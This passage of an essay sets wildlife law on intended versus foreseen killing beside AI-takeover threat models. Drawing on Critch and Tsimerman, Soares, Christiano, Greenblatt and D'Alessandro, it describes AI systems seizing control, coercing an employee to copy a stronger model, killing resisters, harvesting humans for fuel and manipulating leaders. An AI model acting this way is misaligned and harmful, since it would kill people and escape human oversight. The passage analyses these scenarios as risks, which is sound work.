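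This reverses the doctrine of double effect. The hunter uses the bird, which Quinn thought the hardest kind of harm to justify, and he can do it under a general licence, while the logger needs an individual exemption even though he gains nothing from the bird's death.

The law treats hunting and logging differently partly because they happen under different controls. The directive permits hunting only of species with healthy numbers, within limits meant to keep them healthy, and not while the birds are breeding. A clear-cut in May has no such limits, and it destroys eggs and chicks along with any adults that stay. This is a reason to have the law as a way of managing populations, but it doesn't explain why one song thrush's death should be more acceptable because somebody wanted it. If populations are what matter, the Estonian court's suggestion seems fairer to the logger, since it would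 judge both kinds of killing by their effect on numbers.

The European court allowed such considerations at a later stage, when a member state decides whether to grant an exemption. The state may grant one if there is "no other satisfactory solution" and the reason is on a fixed list, which includes preventing serious damage to forests. Whoever decides must then weigh the effect on the bird population, the need for the work and the alternatives. In just-war terms, the logger must show necessity and proportionality. The Estonian companies had never applied for an exemption, so the court declined to say whether they would have qualified.

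### How sure does the killer have to be?

Criminal law has long faced the same question about human victims. Under English law, since the House of Lords decided *R v Woollin* in 1998, a jury may find that a defendant intended a death if he knew that death or serious injury was virtually certain to result from what he did. This covers a man who blows up a plane with people aboard to collect the insurance on the aircraft. Under the American Model Penal Code, which many states have drawn on, he would have killed "knowingly" rather than "purposely", and that is also murder.

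The European test for wildlife is looser, since it requires only that the logger accept the possibility of killing. It is closer to German criminal law, under which someone can be guilty of intentional killing if he recognised that his act might be fatal and reconciled himself to that. The American memo is narrower than either murder rule, because felling a tree is not a take even if the logger is certain that the bats in it will die.

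Suppose each nest has an even chance of surviving when loggers clear the hectare around it. If there is one nest, a logger is far from virtually certain to destroy it, though he has surely accepted the possibility. If there are ten, the chance that all of them survive is about 1 in 1,000, so he is virtually certain to destroy at least one. The odds are the same if the ten nests are spread over ten hectares, which is a reason to doubt the Estonian court's suggestion that one pair per hectare might be too few. At almost any density, a logger who clears a large enough forest can be virtually certain of destroying nests, even though he can't predict which ones.

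Scalia's phrase "a particular animal" excludes deaths where it is certain that some animals will die but no one can predict which ones. Most deaths from land clearing are of this kind.

It would be too harsh to consider every European logger who works in May morally equivalent to a murderer. A murder conviction in England brings a life sentence, while the Estonian Board's order only made two companies wait until summer. Legislators can reasonably set a lower threshold when the result is a delay or an application form.

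### What each line leaves out

The table compares the rules on three ways of harming a protected animal. The American columns apply to listed species and leave out the separate duties of federal agencies.

| What somebody does | United States, 1981–2026 | Fish and Wildlife Service's view since September 2026 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoots it for sport | Take | Take | Deliberate killing, unless hunting rules allow it |
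| Fells the tree it is nesting or roosting in, for timber | Take, unless there is a permit | Not a take | Deliberate killing, unless there is an exemption |
| Clears its breeding site while it is away, so that it later dies or can't breed | Take, if the clearing actually kills or injures it | Not a take | Banned for bats and other strictly protected species; for birds, generally outside the killing ban |

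The new American rule protects landowners from penalties for harm they didn't seek, and they can usually tell whether they are complying. It also removes a perverse incentive in the old definition, which gave an owner who feared losing the use of his land if an endangered bird settled there a reason to fell the trees before one arrived. But the new rule leaves out most of what threatens these animals. The states' complaint quotes Congress's finding, when it passed the Act, that destroying habitat was a greater cause of extinction than hunting. Since the ban no longer covers deaths that are foreseen but not intended, a landowner who knows exactly how many animals his bulldozers will crush has no duty under it to take even a cheap precaution.

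The European approach makes people consider, before they start work, whether it will kill animals and whether they could do it another way. It also applies very broadly. A farmer who mows a meadow full of skylarks' nests in June seems to accept their destruction just as the loggers did. The Estonian companies told the court that no other member state had suspended spring and summer felling in ordinary forests to protect birds under the directive. When nearly everyone breaks a ban, officials have wide discretion over when to enforce it.

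The European ban on killing birds also protects their nests better than the places where they nest. Damaging a breeding site of a Habitats Directive species, such as a bat, is illegal even if the damage is not deliberate, but birds have no equivalent general rule outside protected areas. The Estonian companies could resume work once the Board's orders expired in July. A company planning to flood a valley full of nesting birds could likewise wait until the chicks had flown and fill its reservoir in the autumn, so the nesting sites would be under water when the birds returned in spring.

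## AI scenarios in which people die as a by-product

Under the Fish and Wildlife Service's current reading of the law, a logger may fell a tree full of endangered bats as long as he isn't trying to kill them. A machine that followed the same rule toward people could starve everyone as a side effect of its work without breaking the rule. In some published scenarios of AI catastrophe, people die similarly. In others, machines kill people because they are a threat, because their bodies are useful, or because the machines want them dead.

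### Farmland, fuel and rivals

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe five ways in which AI could lead to the deaths of all or nearly all people. They sort these by who, if anyone, meant to kill: a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals, the AI itself, or no one.

In their unintended scenario, robots win legal rights around 2030 and soon do almost all the work. They also become the economy's main buyers, and people become a minority of voters. In one region after another, covering farmland with solar panels pays better than growing food. Pollution that doesn't harm machines gets worse, and within a few years most people have starved. This is case A with solar panels instead of water, because the machines would have the same electricity if everyone found something else to eat.

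Some people in this scenario fight back, and the machines kill them "as pests". This is removal, as in case B, but Critch and Tsimerman classify the scenario as unintended killing. Their own rule counts a catastrophe as intentional if it results from an intent to kill even a few people. They could reply that people were already starving before the protests, but the protesters wanted to regain political control, and perhaps the farmland with it, so killing them helped keep the panels in place. The farmer who ploughs a grassland and then poisons the animals that come back also combines killing as a side effect with removal.

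Their scenario about an AI with its own intent to kill ends with people being used, as in case C. An AI that runs a social media service bribes and frightens an employee of another company into copying a more capable system for it. The two systems take over the internet and win a war with the help of people who side with them. The survivors live pleasantly until the machines have built an economy that doesn't need people. The machines then harvest living things, including people, as fuel and building material for new AI systems.

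In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives a larger-scale version of case A. An AI that surrounded the sun with collectors to capture its energy would freeze the Earth without touching a person.

Case D is the rarest. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, the hatred comes from human terrorists who use AI, but Christiano's reply to Soares mentions AI systems that may "just not like humans very much".

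| What happens | Who describes it | Valley case |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels replace crops and people starve | Critch and Tsimerman | A |
| Collectors block the sun and the Earth freezes | Soares | A |
| Machines kill people who rebel | Critch and Tsimerman | B |
| An AI kills people so that they can't build a rival to it | Soares | B |
| Machines use living things, including people, as fuel | Critch and Tsimerman; Soares | C |
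| An AI kills people because it dislikes them | Christiano | D |

### Would an indifferent machine bother?

Soares was answering people who expect an AI with no interest in them to leave them alone. He argued that an AI could burn the biosphere for energy and so carry out its other plans sooner. He recalled, without checking the figure, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy it receives from a day of sunlight. Even a small head start would help an AI that wants to reach distant galaxies, because the expansion of the universe is carrying them out of range.

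Soares argued that a wholly indifferent AI will harvest the biosphere if doing so yields more energy than it uses. In reply to the objection that the sun has vastly more energy than the Earth's plants and animals, he said the AI doesn't have to choose and will take both.

Soares gave a similar answer to people who point out that humans haven't killed all the cows. He said people keep cows because they can't yet turn the same matter into something more useful. The number of horses fell sharply after cars arrived, and those that remain are kept because some people like them. On this view, people would survive only if the AI preferred keeping them to whatever it could make out of them. Soares thought that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit about people was almost as hard as getting its values entirely right.

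In his reply to Soares's post, Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing people. He thought it would lose mainly time by sparing them, because industry growing at full speed would ruin the climate, and keeping the Earth livable might slow the AI by about a month. The energy it could get from living things hardly mattered by comparison.

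Christiano argued that sparing humanity would take so little of an AI's resources that even a faint preference about people would decide the outcome. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment, and would spend that much on treating fictional characters well. He didn't see how anyone could be confident that an AI would care less than that about the civilisation that made it.

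He therefore thought other causes of death were more likely than complete indifference. AI systems at war with each other might have to grow fast or seize resources from people to win. Weak AI systems might kill many people during a takeover because they had no other way to make them harmless. Or an AI might want something that people couldn't survive, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre.

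This doesn't make intended killing more likely than killing as a side effect. If an AI strips farmland to build weapons against another AI, the people who lived off that land die as a by-product, much like the animals in case A. War makes sparing them riskier, because the AI could lose everything if it delays by a few days. An AI that turns the Earth into a data centre may also kill people as a side effect. Of the three causes, only killings by weak AI systems are clearly removal.

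Soares answered that he didn't expect long fights over resources, since he thought a single AI could gain a decisive lead. He also thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something *like* people, but it might then replace them with an improved copy, which he counts as killing them. He compared this to people who set out to preserve nature and end up altering it to suit their own taste. He and Christiano disagree more about how likely a completely indifferent AI is than about what it would do.

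### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave estimates for these possibilities in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He called the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. If AI systems seize effectively all power, he expects about half of the people now living to die and puts the chance of human extinction within 300 years at about 25%.

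| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion by the AI systems | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, extinction included; about 30% of people die on average |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion doesn't kill everyone | About 25% of people die on average, on the same condition |
| An active wish to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing them | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |

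In the 75% of cases without extinction, he estimates that about 35% of people die. For a population of 8 billion, that is 2.8 billion people.

Industrial expansion causes the most deaths in these estimates, but it includes more than case A. Greenblatt's examples are boiling the oceans (case A), taking the biosphere apart for energy and materials (case C), and killing people who "mildly get in the way" (case B). He doesn't say how the 30% divides among them. He also counts deaths from a race between AI systems under expansion, whereas Christiano counts them under conflict, which may explain part of the difference in their rankings.

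Like Christiano, Greenblatt thinks AI systems would give up very little by sparing people. Doing so would probably delay their expansion by less than a month and reduce the resources they could eventually reach by well under a billionth. For example, an AI that expects to use its resources for 100 million years, or 1.2 billion months, would lose less than a billionth of that time to a one-month delay.

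An AI that cared only slightly about people might ruin the Earth but keep them in a shelter. Greenblatt thinks preserving the planet would use more of the AI's resources than sheltering people, though probably still less than a billionth of them.

He puts the chance that the AI systems have at least this slight motivation at 85%. They might care a little about people themselves, or expect to meet aliens who would pay for people's survival. He gives three main reasons why a slight motivation might not be enough:

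- Impatience. To an AI that cares mostly about the near future, a month's delay could be very costly.
- Competition. If several AI systems are racing and can't agree to slow down, sparing people could cost any one of them a substantial share of its resources.
- Error. A very small priority may never get any attention. Human organisations are bad at acting on cheap, minor aims that have little to do with their main work.

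He put the chance of such a failure at 20%, then lowered it to 15% because some AI systems might care a great deal about people. Multiplying 85% by 85% gives a 72% chance that people are spared. He reduced the remaining 28% to about 25% because some AI systems might not want rapid expansion.

The result depends heavily on the first 85%. One commenter on the post put the chance that an AI would care even a little at 15% at most. At 15%, with everything else unchanged, people would be spared in only about 13% of takeovers, and expansion would kill a large share of people in the other 87%.

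Another reader, in the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, objected that a billionth of the reachable universe may still be an entire galaxy. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. In the same way, an AI with a slight preference for keeping the Earth might always choose the galaxy.

Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he meant being willing to give up that much. He thought even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. But he agreed that an AI that cared only about how matter ended up arranged wouldn't spare people, because it wouldn't care that they were using the matter first. So the argument that an AI would spare people because doing so takes few resources works only if the AI gives some weight to who is already there.

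Newer forecasts are mostly about whether a takeover will happen. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said there was a high risk of a takeover within three years. According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development went ahead as fast as possible. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition, or soon afterwards if they couldn't keep their environment habitable. The later deaths would be displacement.

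In an interview published that month (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano put the risk of a takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins 2026) quotes a higher figure, perhaps 20%, but this is the chance that AI will stop people living normally within a year, which includes "collateral damage" as well as death and enslavement. If Greenblatt is right that about half of people would die in a takeover, a 10% risk of takeover gives the average person a 5% risk of dying from it, and a 50% risk gives 25%.

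Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic. They write in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, on their book's website, that superintelligent AI will very probably kill everyone if development continues on its current path. Research scientists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade, according to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024).

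### What ten cents would buy

If sparing people would reduce an AI's gains by less than a billionth, killing them as a by-product is very hard to justify, even for someone who fully accepts the doctrine of double effect. The reservoir company stood to gain $100 million, and a billionth of that is ten cents. Clearing the valley in stages would have cost the company 1% of its gain, and using the quarry would have cost 3%. By sparing people, the AI would lose a share of its gains at least ten million times smaller than the company would have lost by clearing in stages, and if it refused, 8 billion people would die.

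Proportionality alone might not rule out what the AI does, since a large enough future might seem to outweigh even 8 billion lives if the AI did anything of value with it. But the AI's conduct fails the tests of due care and necessity, because it could have almost all of that future without the deaths.

The figure of a billionth applies to an AI that already controls everything and takes a very long view, not to the machine firms in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, which are still competing for fields. Suppose a field earns $1,000 a year growing wheat and $3,000 under solar panels. A firm that keeps the wheat gives up two-thirds of the field's possible income, and its rivals outgrow it. Due care therefore requires a much larger sacrifice from this firm than from an AI that rules the world. Still, the firms together could set aside enough land to feed people, and each would lose only a little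 if they shared the cost. Without such an agreement, people starve even though each firm was avoiding a real hardship.

The people who build AI also need to answer for what they foresee. Christiano, whom Gibbs (2026) identifies in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* as a member of OpenAI's nonprofit board, told his audience that an "AI accident" was the most likely cause of death for most of them. The company can't call such deaths unforeseen when a board member has publicly put the risk of a takeover at around 10% in a year, even if "accident" is a natural word because no AI company wants its product to kill anyone. The company is more like the Estonian loggers than the builder whose check missed a colony. According to Gibbs, Christiano has written that the industry, including OpenAI, isn't on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

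### A machine that never aims to kill

Suppose engineers taught an AI one moral rule, never to kill a person intentionally, and it always obeyed. The rule would stop the AI in case D, which wants people dead as an end in itself, but not the AI in case A, which can cover every field with solar panels without intending any of the resulting deaths.

Its protection in cases B and C depends on how broadly the AI understands "intentionally". An AI that feared a rival might permanently cut off a country's electricity to stop every computer there. The deaths from failed water pumps and hospitals would come later and serve no purpose, like the deaths from the company's slow bait. An AI that wanted the carbon in people's bodies could say that it was only collecting carbon. Quinn's broader test, whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in its plan, would cover the second AI but probably not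 the first. Engineers could use the formal test of intention for AI to show that a system doesn't aim at deaths, but a system that passed could still cause them.

The philosopher D’Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that even a much fuller set of moral rules wouldn't guarantee safety. Deontology is the family of moral theories that judge acts by duties and constraints rather than only by results. Many of its supporters hold that it is much worse to cause harm than to fail to do good. D'Alessandro points out where this could lead an AI that applied it rigidly:

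1. Everyone who is born will suffer some harm as well as enjoy some benefits.
2. If causing harm is much worse than failing to benefit, creating a person is wrong unless the benefits to that person greatly outweigh the harms.
3. In a typical life, they may not.
4. So people should stop having children, and humanity should die out.

An AI that reached this conclusion wouldn't need to kill anyone. It might persuade a small group of leaders to adopt its view and impose it on everyone else. D'Alessandro also suggests, in a footnote, that it might legally acquire much of what civilisation depends on and refuse to sell it at affordable prices, making it too expensive to have children. This would displace people without breaking any rule against intended killing, and perhaps without breaking any rule about property.

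The obvious repair is an absolute ban, such as "never kill people", that covers foreseen as well as intended deaths, but D'Alessandro explains why this is difficult. Almost every act has some small chance of causing a death, so an AI that avoided every such risk could do nothing. If the ban applies only above a certain probability, someone has to choose that probability, and the ban still wouldn't rank forbidden acts by how bad they are, which an AI would need if it had to choose between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction.

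These problems get worse when the rule covers side effects, because nearly every action has them. To be safe for people, an AI would need something more like a duty of due care that grows with the number of lives at risk and the chance of losing them.

D'Alessandro says that training an AI on some sets of moral rules might well make it safe. His worst cases require an AI that follows a moral theory even when it leads to human extinction. Most people would give up the theory at that point, but he thinks nobody can rely on an AI to do the same. An AI that had learned from ordinary moral judgements might give it up too, but relying on this would take a lot of trust. He advises putting safety ahead of morality where the two conflict, partly because people can lift a safety restriction later but can't undo an extinction.

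### Are people in the position of the animals?

Sutskever's road builders don't ask animals for permission, and the animals couldn't answer if they did. A machine could ask people and understand their reply, so failing to ask would wrong them in a way that road builders can't wrong animals. But this adds little protection for those who can't speak for themselves. A machine that spared only those who objected could still take land from people in comas and from orphaned babies.

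People can also bargain, at least for now. Greenblatt notes that impatient AI systems would be more willing to make deals with people, since a long struggle for power is worth less to them. Soares expects bargaining to stop working once an AI can turn its trading partners into better ones. Whether people have anything to offer affects how likely they are to survive, but not whether killing them is wrong; otherwise it would be less wrong to kill the poor than the rich.

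A better-founded difference is that people have recognised claims to what they hold. Anyone who wants a family's field needs the family's consent, even if they mean the family no harm. This would make the machines' expansion wrong even where the harm was a side effect, as on Walen's later theory. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, though, the machines may have bought the land legally. People would then have to argue that they keep a claim to enough land to live on, whoever has the deeds. This is the same argument as that of the 200 villagers without deeds, and it is very close to the argument that wild animals have a claim to their valley.

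Christiano thinks an AI is more likely to have some concern for people because they built it, since there are many ways it might come to care a little about the civilisation that created it. Having built the AI is weaker as a moral claim on it. People don't owe their lives to everyone who helped bring them into existence, and the people who train AI systems are a tiny fraction of those who could die. Everyone else is in much the same position as the gliders, who had no part in making the bulldozer. The main difference is that they can still try to influence the people building the AI.

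Whether people can consistently object to an AI killing them as a side effect depends on how they justify killing animals that way. Someone who floods valleys because animals matter very little can still object to an AI that treats people as if they mattered very little, unless they think animals matter little because they are less capable than the people doing the flooding. In that case, a far more capable AI could apply the same reasoning to people. A threshold such as autonomy is a safer basis for the objection because people meet it however capable the AI is, though it leaves out babies.

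Someone who says that farming can't avoid killing animals can object that the AI could avoid killing people by giving up less than a billionth of its gains. This is a strong objection, but anyone who makes it must also accept that people should take cheap precautions to avoid killing animals. A developer who wouldn't pay ten cents to save 20,000 animals can't consistently object to an AI that is just as careless with people.

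If someone's only excuse for animal deaths is that nobody intended them, they can consistently object to an AI that hunts people down, but not to one that kills people as a by-product of building solar panels.

Caring about animals mainly as species implies a standard that almost nobody would accept for humans. American law could permit a company to drown every animal in a valley if the species was thriving elsewhere. By that standard, it would be acceptable for an AI to kill 2.8 billion people if 5.2 billion survived, or to keep only a healthy breeding group alive in a shelter on a ruined planet. People would object that everyone who died had a life to lose, which is also true of individual animals such as possums.

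One reply doesn't depend on being consistent about animals. D'Alessandro recalls a thought experiment by the British philosopher Bernard Williams, in which wise and fair-minded aliens conclude that this part of the universe would be better without people. Williams thought that people would still be right to resist, out of something like loyalty to their own kind. On this view, a man who has cleared a hundred hectares of bush is justified in fighting a machine that comes for his farm, whether or not he can show that the machine is doing anything worse than he did, just as a possum is justified in biting the man clearing its tree.

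Yudkowsky and Soares don't need this reply. They say on their book's website that they care about the welfare of minds in general, including minds with nothing like a human body or human values. Their comparisons describe how a strong being might treat a weak one, and they can object to the treatment in both cases.
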